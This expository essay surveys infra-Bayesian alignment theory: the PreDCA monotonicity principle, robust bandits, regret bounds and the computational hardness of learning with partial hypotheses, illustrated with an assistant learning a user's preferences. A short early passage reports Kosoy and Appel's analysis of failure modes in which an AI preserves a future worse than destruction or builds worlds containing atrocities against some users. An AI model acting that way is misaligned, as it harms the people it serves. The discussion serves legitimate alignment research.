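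This can make an agent that plans for the worst case indifferent to relieving pain. Suppose a certain program amounts to a patient in pain. Without an anaesthetic, the world runs the program with a probability between 0.9 and 1. With an anaesthetic, the probability is between 0 and 1. The worst case is a probability of 1 either way.

| Value if the world runs the program | Guarantee without anaesthetic | Guarantee with anaesthetic |
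|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

If the agent dislikes the program, Murphy can always choose a probability of 1, so the anaesthetic doesn't change the guarantee. Only a program the agent likes can affect its decision.

An agent that obeys the principle can still care about some suffering. It can rank a comfortable patient above the same patient in pain, provided it ranks both above no patient at all. It will then give the anaesthetic if this guarantees that the world runs the comfortable program. But it can't rank the patient in pain below no patient at all. Dana might want a vet to put down a dog in incurable pain for the dog's own sake, and no utility function that obeys the principle can express this. If PreDCA were limited to such functions, it would have to attribute her visit to the vet to something else, such as a wish to stop hearing the dog whimper.

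Kosoy and Appel considered how badly an AI would behave if it applied the principle to a user who doesn't share it, and found two kinds of mistake. The AI might preserve a future that is worse than the destruction of everything, but they argue that something must already have gone terribly wrong if those are the only options. It might also create several disconnected worlds, some good and some bad, because under their construction the best one determines the value. An AI usually has no incentive to do this, but one that serves several people could have reason to make a separate world for each, and Alice's ideal world might contain atrocities against Bob. They conclude that the harm may be small in practice, but warn that they could have overlooked other failures.

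They considered four responses, listed roughly from most to least plausible:

- Perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but humans are not perfect physicalists, since nothing in our evolution required it. The theory would then need an account of Cartesian agents living in a physicalist world.
- The mathematics is wrong somewhere. One cheap repair is to assume that the world runs no more programs than the hypothesis requires, but they expected this to damage the agent's ability to learn.
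- No agent can be certain that death is the end. Someone who seems to prefer death to agony may be giving some probability to an afterlife.
- The principle is right, and people should accept its consequences.

The third response seems unlikely to help with Dana's dog, because Dana may have no view about what happens to dogs after death. When a reader asked how the theory could model humans, who easily imagine fates worse than death, Kosoy began her reply with "The short answer is, I don't know." In a review about a year after publication, she called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory and wrote that every solution she knew required accepting something philosophically strange. She still considered PreDCA the most promising direction she knew for solving alignment.

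### A version without the principle

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* takes up the second response. It defines a "conservative" bridge transform that keeps only the distributions from the original one in which as few programs run as the hypothesis allows. It then adds back what is needed to pass the test of replacing one table of outputs with another. In the umbrella example, the probability that the world runs D becomes exactly 0.6. In the anaesthetic example, it becomes 0.9 without the drug and 0 with it, so an agent that values the pain at −1 has guarantees of −0.9 and 0, and now has a reason to give the anaesthetic.

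This removes the formal obstacle to wanting a program not to run, but Kosoy and Appel's warning about learning applies to the central step. Under the original transform, describing the world in finer detail can only narrow the agent's belief about which programs run. Suppose a hypothesis describes a hospital by what the patients report, and no program for pain is running on that description. A more detailed hypothesis about their nerves then implies that one is. The second belief refines the first under the original transform, which had left this possibility open, but contradicts it under the conservative transform, which had ruled it out. This may make learning harder for an agent that moves from coarse hypotheses to finer ones.

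### Partial physics and a complete utility function

An agent's values can rest on an incomplete theory. Kosoy and Appel discuss an agent that wants as many diamonds as possible. It needs a theory of physics that defines "diamond", but the theory may leave much unspecified, and Knightian uncertainty can represent the gaps. They think human preferences are similar, but rest on an implicit theory of people and social life. They leave open how to handle a theory that includes chance.

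The utility function defined on such a theory is still complete. PreDCA's formula gives probabilities to candidates, each of which assigns a number to every combination of running programs, including combinations Dana has never thought about. No candidate covers only her life at the office and leaves the rest open. If she thinks like an economist at work and a hippie at the weekend, the formula has to fit one function to both or count one of the two as a mistake.

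Kosoy expects imperfect agents to fit several utility functions, and suspects that the AI could choose among them arbitrarily or by some risk-averse method. A risk-averse method could keep every function with a high enough score and apply maximin to the set, which would bring partial hypotheses into how the protocol handles values. Kosoy and Appel list uncertainty about the loss function as a direction for future research. Including this uncertainty would add another variable to each hypothesis, much like the value parameter θ, and they would first have to work out how the bridge transform should treat that variable.

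## What can be learned when every hypothesis is partial

Before an assistant can act well on anyone's utility function, it has to learn how the world and the person behave. Learning theorists have proved that this is possible in several settings where every hypothesis leaves something unspecified. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) explain that older methods for learning with an inaccurate model aren't enough, because they typically need the model to be a good approximation in every situation, while realistic models are often accurate only in some. For example, a model of Dana might work only at the office.

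### The robust bandit

A robust bandit is a repeated choice in which each hypothesis assigns every option a credal set of outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe it as a game of T rounds. (Kosoy's original name for it was "imprecise bandit".) At the start, an adversary picks the true hypothesis, h\*, from a set that the learner knows, but doesn't reveal which one it is. Each round then has four steps:

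1. The learner picks an option x.
2. The adversary picks a distribution from h\*(x), the credal set that h\* assigns to x.
3. Chance draws an outcome y from this distribution, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner gets the reward r(x, y). It knows the function r from the start.

The adversary is again Murphy, but the learner now has to discover which constraints Murphy must obey. Murphy can pick a different distribution every round and react to everything the learner has done.

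Let v\*(x) be the lowest expected reward that any distribution in h\*(x) gives, and let V\* be the highest v\*(x) of any option. V\* is the best guarantee per round available to someone who knows h\* but not the adversary's choices. The learner's regret is

R_T = T × V\* − the learner's expected total reward.

A learner succeeds if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, because its average shortfall per round then shrinks towards zero. If the regret is √T, the average shortfall is 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000.

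This benchmark can be easy to meet. In an invented example, an assistant orders Dana's lunch every day from a café or a deli. Under the true hypothesis, the café's lunches are worth exactly 0.5 and the deli's are worth at least 0.4 on average. The deli's lunches are actually worth 0.9 every day. V\* is 0.5, so an assistant that always orders from the café has no regret. If the benchmark were the best single option in hindsight, the same assistant's regret after a year would be 146.

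Appel and Kosoy accept the weaker benchmark because the stronger one can be impossible to meet. They cite a family of sequential problems in which regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the number of steps.

The learner can do better than this example suggests if it has sharper hypotheses. It is also true that the deli's lunches are worth at least 0.85. Appel and Kosoy point out that a learner with low regret under every hypothesis in its set must roughly match the best guarantee that any true hypothesis offers. So if the set includes the sharper claim about the deli, the assistant must average about 0.85.

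### Optimism between hypotheses

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives an algorithm that is pessimistic within each hypothesis but optimistic when choosing between them. Among the hypotheses that fit the evidence so far, it finds the one with the highest guarantee and repeatedly takes the option that is best under it. Once the outcomes rule out a substantial part of the set, it discards the hypotheses that no longer fit and chooses again.

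A simplified case shows why this works. Suppose the assistant has two hypotheses. Both guarantee 0.5 from the deli, but one guarantees 0.7 from the café and the other only 0.3. The assistant assumes the more favourable one is true and orders from the café. If the lunches keep averaging at least 0.7, Dana does better than the deli's guarantee, whichever hypothesis is true. If the average falls clearly below 0.7, the assistant discards the favourable hypothesis and switches to the deli. The adversary gains nothing by serving good lunches for months and then bad ones, because the average is still close to 0.7 when the assistant switches.

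The assistant may never find out which hypothesis is true. Kosoy and Pathak make a similar point about their algorithm, which doesn't need to learn about possibilities the adversary never uses.

Kosoy proves that regret grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors, for a class of linear hypotheses. There can be infinitely many options. The main conditions are:

- A hypothesis constrains only the average outcome, and does so with equations.
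- A finite list of unknown numbers determines the hypothesis, and these numbers enter the equations linearly.
- The reward is a known function of the option and the outcome, and doesn't change too abruptly with the outcome.

One of her examples is a city that sets its traffic lights every day. Residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but the split between the beach and the cinema is hard to predict and may depend on the weather, the films or the lights themselves. The learner has to estimate the total number of trips, while the adversary controls the split. The split can change abruptly when a light's duration crosses some threshold, which rules out the usual bandit methods.

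The restriction to equations excludes many natural statements about people, such as "Dana has tea on at least 80% of mornings," though it allows "Dana has tea on 80% of mornings on average." Kosoy shows that this restriction is hard to remove. She describes a family of inequalities, with a dimension D, for which regret must grow at least as fast as T to the power (D − 3)/(D − 1). When D is 21, that is T^0.9, so the average shortfall takes about 10 billion rounds to fall by a factor of ten. Her example has infinitely many options. With only a few, such as a café and a deli, existing algorithms for adversarial bandits achieve regret of order √T.

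The regret bound also includes two geometric quantities. One, written S, measures how sharply the equations cut across the boundary of the space of outcomes. Suppose average outcomes lie in a disc of radius 1 and a hypothesis restricts them to a line. If the line only touches the edge, it allows a single point. A learner that estimates the line 0.01 too close to the centre will treat points about 0.14 away from that point as possible, and its estimate of the worst case can be wrong by the same amount. If the line runs through the centre, the same error moves the worst case by only about 0.01. S is 0 for the line that touches the edge, and the regret bound grows in proportion to 1/S as S approaches 0.

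The other quantity, R, roughly measures how unevenly errors in the unknown numbers affect predictions for different options. Kosoy proves that any bound of this type must depend on both S and R. In one of her examples, if R is as large as T^1.5, regret is proportional to T whatever algorithm the learner uses.

S is not very small when a hypothesis makes only simple statements about probabilities. S equals 1 if the hypothesis fixes the probability of one event, as the model of Dana's groceries did. If the hypothesis fixes the probabilities of four logically independent events, S is at least 1/4.

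Learning can be much faster when wrong hypotheses are easy to detect. Regret grows only with the logarithm of T if, whenever the optimistic choice is bad, the outcomes the learner expects from it differ from the possible ones by at least some fixed margin.

### Hypotheses as bettors

Appel and Kosoy extend the theory beyond linear hypotheses. Their "fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient" measures how much reward a learner could still lose when its forecasts are within a small distance ε of fitting the true hypothesis. If this coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the learner has a good enough forecasting method, its regret grows no faster than T^c for some c < 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can achieve such a bound.

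One forecasting method is a simulated betting market in which each hypothesis is a bettor. A hypothesis bets only when the market's forecast falls outside its credal set. The market chooses forecasts that keep the bettors' total wealth constant whatever happens. If the forecasts kept departing from a true hypothesis, that hypothesis would keep winning until its wealth exceeded the total, which is impossible. The forecasts must therefore come close to fitting every true hypothesis.

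This solves the earlier problem, in which a Bayesian learner lost its correct rule about the even bits because of a wrong guess about the odd ones. In the market, a hypothesis that constrains only the even bits makes no bets on the odd ones, so they can't bankrupt it.

The method also learns with little total error. The error in each round is measured by a squared distance between 0 and 1. With a thousand hypotheses, the total stays below about 12 with 99% probability, however long the learner continues.

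Forecasts that fit the true hypothesis aren't enough to earn a good reward, however. Suppose the true hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from an option that always yields 0.8, while the market keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast fits the hypothesis but is always too high. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor that profits whenever the market overestimates the reward.

### One recommended action per situation

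Appel and Kosoy also apply the theory to sequences of decisions, in which an action affects what happens next. The learner goes through T episodes, each starting afresh and lasting a fixed number of steps. At each step it sees the current state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to another state. A hypothesis assigns a credal set of rewards and next states to every action in every state. Apart from limits on the size of the rewards, these credal sets can take any form, so there are too many possibilities to learn them directly.

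The solution is to learn much simpler hypotheses, called partial halfspace models. For each state and step, such a model recommends one action. It includes a function f that gives each possible next state a number between 0 and 1, and a constant c. Its only prediction is that, if the learner takes the recommended action,

the expected value of (reward + f(next state)) is at least c.

It predicts nothing about the other actions.

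For example, suppose Dana comes home tired and the model recommends ordering dinner. Let f be 0.6 if she is rested afterwards and 0.2 if she is still tired, and let c be 0.7. If ordering has an average immediate reward of 0.3, the model implies that she is rested afterwards at least half the time. If the average reward is 0.5, the model allows any probability of her being rested. It doesn't predict what would happen if the assistant cooked or played music.

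Appel and Kosoy show that every hypothesis in their original class has a partial halfspace model that can replace it. A suitable model recommends the action with the best guarantee in each state. The constant c is the total reward the learner can guarantee from that state onwards, and f gives the same guarantee for each next state. If the original hypothesis is true, so is the halfspace model, and following the model's recommendations guarantees the same total reward, so the learner can ignore most of what the original hypothesis predicts.

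This is encouraging for anyone who wants to act on a partial model of a person. Dana's statement "When I'm tired, order dinner and the evening will be fine" is close to a partial halfspace model. An assistant with such a model for every situation doesn't need to know how Dana would react to everything else it might do.

The guarantee itself is weak for an assistant with a single user. With s states, a actions and h steps per episode, Appel and Kosoy's bound on regret is

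h × √(s³ × a × T),

apart from logarithmic factors. Rewards in this setting are small enough that regret can never exceed T. With 10 states, 5 actions and 4 steps, the bound is above T until the learner has been through 80,000 episodes, which would take 219 years at one a day. It covers the worst case, so an assistant might learn much faster in practice. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is also too slow to run on large problems.

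### Predicting a set of acceptable choices

Some systems offer several suggestions and let the user pick. Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studies learners that predict a set of labels in this way, with the example of an app that suggests emojis for a message. Each hypothesis h assigns every situation x a set h(x) of possible labels, with no probabilities. The learner predicts a set α and then sees the actual label y. Its prediction is correct if

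y is in α, and every label in α is also in h\*(x).

The learner makes an overconfidence mistake if its prediction α leaves out the actual label, and an underconfidence mistake if α contains a label that the true hypothesis rules out. Because underconfidence counts as a mistake, the learner can't just predict every label each time.

Kosoy proves that, with finitely many labels, the number of mistakes the best learner makes in the worst case can follow only three patterns. To illustrate them, suppose Dana sometimes eats in and sometimes takes food away, but at some restaurants she only eats in. The assistant has to predict what she might do at each restaurant she visits.

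| What the assistant knows in advance | Mistakes in N visits |
|---|---|
| Exactly one of n restaurants is eat-in only | At most n − 1 |
| Exactly one restaurant is eat-in only, and the list of restaurants is endless | About √N |
| Any number of restaurants on an endless list may be eat-in only | N |

With n restaurants, the assistant can predict "eat in" at each one until it sees her take food away there. With this rule, it makes at most one mistake at each of the n − 1 ordinary restaurants.

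This strategy fails on an endless list because the assistant could make a mistake at every new restaurant. Predicting both labels everywhere also fails, since Dana may keep going back to the eat-in restaurant. The assistant would be wrong each time and never find out, because she could also eat in at an ordinary restaurant. Over 10,000 visits, the assistant can compromise by predicting both labels at each restaurant until Dana has eaten in there 100 times without taking food away, and only "eat in" from then on. It makes at most 100 mistakes at the eat-in restaurant. At most 100 other restaurants can reach the threshold, and the assistant makes at most one mistake at each, so the total is at most 200.

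Two versions of the Littlestone dimension, a standard measure of how many mistakes an adversary can force, determine which pattern applies. If Kosoy's ambiguous version is finite, it sets a fixed limit on the number of mistakes. If it is infinite, the number grows roughly as √N, provided that a learner who saw the whole set h\*(x) after each prediction would make a limited number of mistakes. If even that learner's mistakes would be unlimited, the adversary can force a mistake every time.

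A learner can stop making mistakes and still have a poor idea of what someone would accept. If Dana would happily take noodles home but never does, the assistant can leave this out of its predictions forever and still be correct by Kosoy's standard. Kosoy notes that the learner isn't guaranteed to recover all of h\*(x), because the adversary may never choose some of its members. The theory also assumes that the true hypothesis is in the learner's set and has no exceptions. A single takeaway from the eat-in restaurant would violate this assumption.

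### When the assistant can't see the reward

In a robust bandit, the learner can calculate its reward from the option and the outcome. An assistant can't do this with Dana's lunch, because it can see which lunch arrived but not how much she enjoyed it. In the earlier notation, it observes the outcome ω, but the utility U(ω, θ) also depends on her value parameter θ.

The earlier train-seat example, where either the window or the aisle is worth 1 to Dana and the other 0, shows how much difference this makes. Suppose she travels every day and the assistant sees only that she took the seat it booked. Each booking is worth 1 under one hypothesis and 0 under the other, so the total values of T bookings under the two hypotheses add up to T. Someone who knew her taste would achieve a total of T under either hypothesis. The assistant's two regrets therefore add up to T, so at least one of them is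 T/2 or more. The assistant doesn't improve with experience, even though no mistake harms the next trip.

Kosoy's algorithm depends on optimism leading either to a good reward or to evidence that the optimistic hypothesis is wrong, but here it may lead to neither. If the assistant assumes that Dana loves window seats, it will book one every day, and if she hates them, nothing it observes will contradict the assumption. The pessimistic bettor in Appel and Kosoy's market has the same problem, because nobody can settle a bet on an unobserved reward.

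The designer could make the reward visible again by giving each outcome its lowest utility under any θ. But both seats would then score 0, so V\* would be 0 and every booking would count as free of regret. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* describes a similar problem for Bayesian agents. Replacing a hidden reward with its expected value, given what the agent has observed, doesn't change the expected utility of any policy, but it does change the regret. Regret is then measured against an agent that knows how the world behaves but acts as if it still didn't know the reward.

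The post's own solution is to allow only rewards that make some observable difference. In its example, Alice lives in Dominica and donates to the Against Malaria Foundation. She may never see the person she helps, but somebody could check on that person. If she cared instead about a being whose condition had no observable effects, no learner could find out how well that being was doing.

Kosoy proves that, for this restricted kind of reward, there is always an experiment that estimates the reward correctly on average. The estimate is for the state of the world when the experiment began, which the experiment may disturb. She imagines a machine that makes paperclips inside a closed box and ruins them if someone opens the shutter to look. An assistant that interrupts a film to ask Dana whether she is enjoying it has a milder version of this problem.

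An agent that can see everything physical still needs to experiment. In another of the post's examples, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can tell gold from silver by sight but doesn't know which is heavier, so it has to test one. The assistant is in the same position with the seats.

The post also derives a regret bound for such agents. The bound requires that the experiments end within a limited average time, that the agent can observe the state of the world, and that no mistake is irreversible. Each hypothesis is an ordinary probabilistic model, so a bound for partial hypotheses would need a new proof.

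The existing robust results carry over directly in one case. Suppose Dana rates every trip at no cost, and her average rating equals her average utility under every distribution that the true hypothesis allows. The assistant can then treat the rating as its reward, and the regret bounds also apply to her utility. If the two averages can differ by up to b, the guarantee weakens by 2b per round, since the error can affect both V\* and the total reward. With b = 0.05, the assistant could lose 0.1 on every trip, however long it learns.

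If Dana doesn't volunteer ratings, the assistant has to ask. Suppose each question adds 0.05 to the regret, and each answer is true with a probability of at least 0.8 whatever she has said before. The assistant could ask her 52 times before the first trip and act on the majority answer. Its expected regret over 10,000 trips would then be below 4, including 2.6 from the questions. As with the question about the restaurant, this works only because the hypothesis links her answers to θ. Without that link, the regret under one of the hypotheses would again be at least T/2.

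The approach needs an addition to handle irreversible mistakes. The post suggests combining it with "delegative reinforcement learning", in which an agent consults an adviser and so avoids the traps the adviser knows about. Kosoy thought it plausible that one could prove learnability for this combination. Dana could be the adviser, but she could then protect the assistant only from mistakes she can foresee.

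## What it costs to compute with partial hypotheses

Regret bounds measure how many choices a learner needs, but not how long it computes before each one. Kosoy acknowledged that her original analysis of robust bandits left out computing time, and asked when a learner with low regret could run efficiently.

Computing with a partial hypothesis can be hard in three ways. The learner has to store a set of distributions. Even if it knows which hypothesis is true, it has to find the option with the best guarantee, which computer scientists call planning. If it doesn't know, it also has to learn the hypothesis from outcomes. A problem that is easy in one of these respects can still be infeasible in another.

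### Storing a set of distributions

The program by Aryal and colleagues stores a hypothesis as a list of corners, and the model of Dana's food and print purchases had only four. Suppose a larger model covers 20 different meals and gives each a definite probability, but leaves the probability of buying a print unspecified. For each meal, Murphy can choose separately whether Dana buys a print in the weeks she eats it. Each combination of choices is a corner, so the set has 2²⁰ corners, about a million, and each additional meal doubles that number.

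The same set takes only 20 equations to write down, one for each meal's probability. Its lower expectations are also easy to compute without the corners, by taking the worse of "print" and "no print" for each meal.

The best format depends on what the modeller wants to do with the hypotheses. A union of two hypotheses needs only their two lists of corners. A weighted mixture pairs every corner of one hypothesis with every corner of the other, so mixing ten hypotheses with four corners each can produce up to 4¹⁰ points, again about a million. Some of these points may be averages of others, but the program has to find those before it can drop them. An intersection is awkward to compute from lists of corners, because new corners appear where the boundaries of the two sets cross, but with lists of constraints the modeller just joins the lists.

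Neither format helps if there are too many outcomes. A hypothesis about 30 yes-or-no choices covers roughly a billion possible histories. Aryal and colleagues avoid this problem in their bandits because the rounds are independent, so the program records only the number of pulls and rewards for each arm. They leave continuous states and large hypothesis classes to future work.

### A case with an efficient learner

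Kosoy and Pathak ask which robust bandits have an efficient learner. They require the learner's computing time to grow no faster than some power of the problem size and the number of rounds, T. For a problem of a given size, the learner's regret must also grow no faster than T^c for some fixed c below 1. Without the regret condition, a learner could use an exponentially slow method and still meet the time condition by stalling until enough rounds had passed.

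In their main case, an option x is a list of numbers, like the settings of several dials, and an outcome y is a list of measurements. The conditions are:

- The possible settings fill a ball, so their overall distance from some central setting has a limit. The possible outcomes also fill a ball.
- The reward is a known weighted sum of the settings and measurements.
- Each hypothesis consists of equations of the form Cy + Bx + d = 0, where y is the average outcome. The learner doesn't know C, B or d.
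- Every option allows at least one average outcome.
- The solutions of the equations never come too close to merely touching the edge of the ball of outcomes. The quantity S from Kosoy's regret bound measures this.

Murphy can choose any distribution whose average satisfies the equations.

For example, suppose an assistant plans Dana's evenings with a single dial x, from −1 (quiet) to 1 (sociable). It measures how much she talks, y₁, and how rested she is the next day, y₂. The pair (y₁, y₂) always lies in a disc of radius 1, and the reward is y₂. The true hypothesis is that y₁ averages 0.6x. It doesn't constrain y₂ directly, so Murphy can lower y₂ until the average reaches the edge of the disc, which gives a guarantee of

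−√(1 − 0.36x²).

This is −1 in the middle of the dial and −0.8 at either end. The ends are better because y₂ can't be as bad within the disc when y₁ is large, whether positive or negative.

The guarantee has the same bowl shape whenever the equations are affine, as here, and the reward is linear. A setting halfway between two others never guarantees more than the average of their guarantees, so the planner can always find a best option on the boundary of the allowed settings. With one parameter, it only has to compare the two extreme values. With many parameters, the boundary may have many local maxima, and climbing to the nearest one need not lead to the highest.

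### Learning with an ellipsoid

Kosoy and Pathak combine each option and outcome into one list of numbers, w = (1, x, y). The true hypothesis requires the average w to lie in some flat subspace, such as a plane through the origin. If the learner could see exact averages, each surprising one would reveal a new direction in this subspace. It sees only random outcomes, so it keeps an ellipsoid that is long in the directions it has seen and thin in the others.

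The ellipsoid starts out tiny. In their simpler algorithm, the learner works in blocks of n rounds:

1. It looks for an option with no possible outcome inside the ellipsoid and chooses it if there is one. Otherwise, it works out the worst reward inside the ellipsoid for each option and chooses the option for which this is highest.
2. It uses that option for n rounds and averages the outcomes.
3. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, it enlarges the ellipsoid to include it.

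Kosoy's earlier algorithm started with many hypotheses and discarded those that didn't fit. This algorithm starts by assuming that Murphy can do almost nothing and allows for other actions only after Murphy has taken them, so its guarantees are optimistic.

The regret has two sources. A block that ends with an enlargement can cost as much as n times the range of rewards. But each enlargement increases the ellipsoid's volume by a factor of at least 1.4, and the limits on settings and outcomes restrict how large it can grow, so the number of enlargements rises only with the logarithm of n. In the other blocks, averaging n outcomes leaves an error of about 1/√n, so the T rounds together cost about T/√n. Apart from constants and logarithms, the total is

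n + T/√n.

Over a million rounds, the best block length is 10,000, and each term is then 10,000. In general, regret grows as T^(2/3).

### Replacing a max-min with a maximum

In step 1, the learner finds the minimum reward for each option and chooses the option with the highest minimum. Murphy's average outcome must lie in both the ball of possible outcomes and the ellipsoid. The learner can treat this as an intersection of two hypotheses and use the method that gave a guarantee of 0.5 for the bet that Dana has tea only in the morning. It splits the reward into one part for the ball and one for the ellipsoid, then adds the lowest value of each. With the best split, this total equals the true minimum.

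Mathematicians call this method duality. The two separate minimums have simple formulas, so the learner no longer has to solve a minimization for each option. It can search for the best option and the best split together, as a single maximization.

This maximization is still not a standard easy kind, because it multiplies the settings by the numbers that describe the split. Using balls lets Kosoy and Pathak write the problem with nine quadratic constraints, however many dials and measurements there are. An algorithm Daniel Bienstock published in 2016 solves such problems efficiently to any desired accuracy if the number of constraints is fixed. His result doesn't cover cubes, because a cube in n dimensions needs 2n constraints.

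### From T^(2/3) to √T

The simpler algorithm wastes time when an outcome is very surprising, because it always finishes the block. The improved one measures how surprising an outcome is. Let p(x, y) be 1 on the surface of the ellipsoid, less inside it and more outside. The learner now scores each option by

the minimum of r(x, y) + λp(x, y) over all possible outcomes y,

where r is the reward and λ is a penalty. Murphy may use any outcome, but the score treats surprising ones as less of a threat. The learner chooses the option with the highest score and recalculates the average outcome after every round. It ends the block and enlarges the ellipsoid once the number of rounds multiplied by the p of the average reaches 1. If p stays at 0.25, this takes four rounds, and if it stays at 0.0001, it takes 10,000.

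Each block then adds about λ to the regret, plus about 1/λ for every round in the block. The number of blocks grows with the logarithm of T, so λ = √T balances the two terms. Over a million rounds, each term is about 1,000 instead of 10,000, again apart from constants and logarithms. No learner can achieve regret that grows more slowly than √T, because these problems include ordinary linear bandits, where that limit is already known.

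The omitted factors are large. For a problem with three dials, four measurements, rewards between −1 and 1, and the most favourable value of S, the proved bound doesn't fall below the largest possible regret until about three trillion rounds. A better choice of λ would reduce this to about two billion. The learner may do much better than its bound, but Kosoy and Pathak report no experiments.

Kosoy and Pathak disclose at the end of the preprint that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model derived the improvement to √T from their accumulated notes. They proved the T^(2/3) bound and the hardness results mostly by themselves, with some help from GPT models in finding literature. They had models draft the appendix of detailed proofs from notes and writing guidelines, then revised the drafts over several rounds. They describe the main text as largely human-written.

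### Where planning becomes hard

Kosoy and Pathak show that small changes to their main case make planning NP-hard. This means that a fast method for planning would also yield fast methods for a large family of famous problems. Most computer scientists believe no such methods exist.

In the table, a polytope is a shape with flat faces and corners, such as a cube. A simplex is a polytope with one more corner than it has dimensions, such as a triangle or a tetrahedron. The "No" entries are based on the assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solution.

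| Options | Outcomes | Constraints | Efficient learner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Affine | Yes |
| Simplex | Ball | Affine | Yes |
| General polytope | Ball | Affine | No |
| Ball | Simplex | Affine | No |
| Ball | Ball | Trilinear | No |

In the last three rows, learning is hard because planning is hard and an efficient learner can be used to plan. Someone who knows the hypothesis can simulate Murphy's worst choices, run the learner against them, and take the option the learner used in a randomly chosen round. The learner's average shortfall becomes small after enough rounds, so this option is probably close to the best.

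**Options in a polytope.** Dana wants to divide guests between two tables so that as many quarrelling pairs as possible are separated. This is MAX-CUT, an NP-hard problem. It becomes a robust bandit if each guest has a dial from −1 to 1 and each quarrelling pair has a measurement whose average is proportional to the difference between their dials. The reward is another measurement, which the hypothesis leaves open. As with Dana's evenings, large differences leave less room in the ball for a bad reward. A best option therefore sets every dial to one end or the other, with as many quarrelling pairs as possible at opposite ends. With 20 guests, the polytope of dial settings has about a million corners to choose from. If the settings had to lie in a ball instead, finding the best ones would be a routine linear algebra calculation.

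**Options in a simplex.** A simplex has few corners for the planner to check, only 21 with 20 dials. No setting between corners is better than choosing a corner at random with suitable probabilities. The learner can therefore treat the corners as 21 options and use Exp3, a standard algorithm that chooses at random and gradually favours options that have given high rewards. Its regret grows as the square root of the product of T and the number of dials, ignoring logarithmic factors.

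**Outcomes in a simplex.** The probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes form a simplex, so this case is close to the models of Dana's tea and groceries. In the hard example, outcomes come in pairs, and the option determines the difference between the two probabilities in each pair. The reward is the total probability of the paired outcomes. Murphy makes these probabilities as small as the differences allow, so each pair contributes the absolute value of its difference. The planner has to choose which differences to make positive and which to make negative, and with n pairs there are 2ⁿ combinations. Finding the best combination again solves MAX-CUT.

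**Trilinear constraints** are equations that multiply a setting, an unknown number and a measurement together. Kosoy and Pathak chain these equations so that some measurements are proportional to the product of three adjustable quantities. Finding the best settings then gives the size of the largest group of people in a network who all know one another, which is another NP-hard problem. Each option in this example has only one possible average outcome, so Murphy cannot influence the expected reward. Planning is hard because of how the options affect the outcomes, not because the hypothesis leaves anything open.

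Kosoy's original class of hypotheses allowed trilinear constraints, so her √T regret bound didn't imply that a computer could run the learner in reasonable time. However, NP-hardness concerns the worst cases in a family of problems, so an assistant's actual planning problems might be easier.

Learning without partial hypotheses can be just as hard computationally. The usual alternative is agnostic learning, which makes no assumption about the environment and only tries to match the best strategy in a given class. Kosoy and Pathak point out that even in ordinary prediction, many natural problems are intractable for agnostic learning but would be easy if the truth were in the class.

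### When planning is easy but learning is hard

A final example separates learning from planning. Dana has 100 friends, and the assistant invites ten of them to each dinner party. The reward is the share of the 45 pairs of guests who get on. Under the true hypothesis, ten particular friends all get on with one another, and any other pair may or may not.

Planning is trivial for anyone who knows the hypothesis, since inviting the named group guarantees the full reward of 1. The assistant doesn't know the hypothesis, but after each dinner it sees a chart of which friends get along, including those who weren't invited. The chart is the same every time, so after the first dinner the assistant has all the information it will ever get.

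The assistant still has to find ten mutual friends among about 17 trillion possible groups. Any group with a quarrelling pair loses at least 1/45 of the reward at every dinner, so the assistant can keep its regret low only by finding a group with no such pair. Finding such a group is NP-hard when the group size can grow with the number of friends. The example shows that fast planning doesn't guarantee fast learning, though it lies outside the main case because its reward multiplies options by outcomes.

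### A tractable model of Dana

Kosoy and Pathak don't discuss models of preferences, but one can imagine a model of Dana that meets their conditions. The dials could control how much the assistant changes her usual week, such as how often she cooks and how much she spends. The outcomes could be her sleep, the hours she spends with her mother, and her rating of the week. The reward is the rating. The assistant therefore knows the reward function, and the hypothesis contains what it doesn't know about her values:

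average rating = c₁ × sleep + c₂ × hours with her mother + c₃ × cooking + c₄.

The numbers c₁ to c₄ are unknown, and Dana's sleep and hours with her mother are averages too. The model only relates these averages to her rating, which must reflect what she values. It doesn't predict how much she will sleep or see her mother.

Adding realistic details soon takes the model outside the tractable case, which requires the assistant's changes to share one overall limit. If cooking and spending had separate limits, the options would form a square, and with many settings they would form a high-dimensional cube. If time with Dana's mother mattered more in weeks when the assistant had Dana cook, the equation would multiply a setting by a measurement, as trilinear constraints do.

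Yes-or-no facts are also a problem, since their averages fill a cube instead of a ball. The modeller could enclose the cube in a ball, which keeps the hypothesis true but lets Murphy use averages that no real week could produce. If the only facts are vegetables and prints, and vegetables have a probability of 0.8, the "probability" of a print can be anything from −0.14 to 1.14. That may do little harm, but with 100 facts the range can be −4.5 to 5.5, which makes the guarantee worthless.

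The assistant could avoid these difficulties by choosing from a dozen ready-made plans for the week. It could then use Exp3, which does not require computing with hypotheses, but what it learned about one plan would not help it judge another.

### Oracles and models built from parts

One way to study hard problems is to suppose that the learner has an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers one kind of question without using any compute. The dinner party example shows that a planning oracle isn't enough for efficient learning in general. Kosoy and Pathak ask whether some natural set of oracles would be. They cite a related positive result for adversaries that must spread their choices over many outcomes. In that setting, an oracle that optimizes over the hypothesis class makes efficient learning possible, but the learner knows the credal set from the start. They also hope to extend their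 techniques to Appel and Kosoy's sequences of decisions, for which no one has found an efficient learner.

A learner could also build hypotheses from parts. Thirty partial models of Dana have over a billion intersections, so a learner can't consider them all. A compositional learner would add one part at a time, for example by keeping its rule for Dana's work while it looked for a rule for her home. In *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding proposal for her research group, Kosoy expects a theory of such learners to explain how they can learn with exponentially less data and computation.

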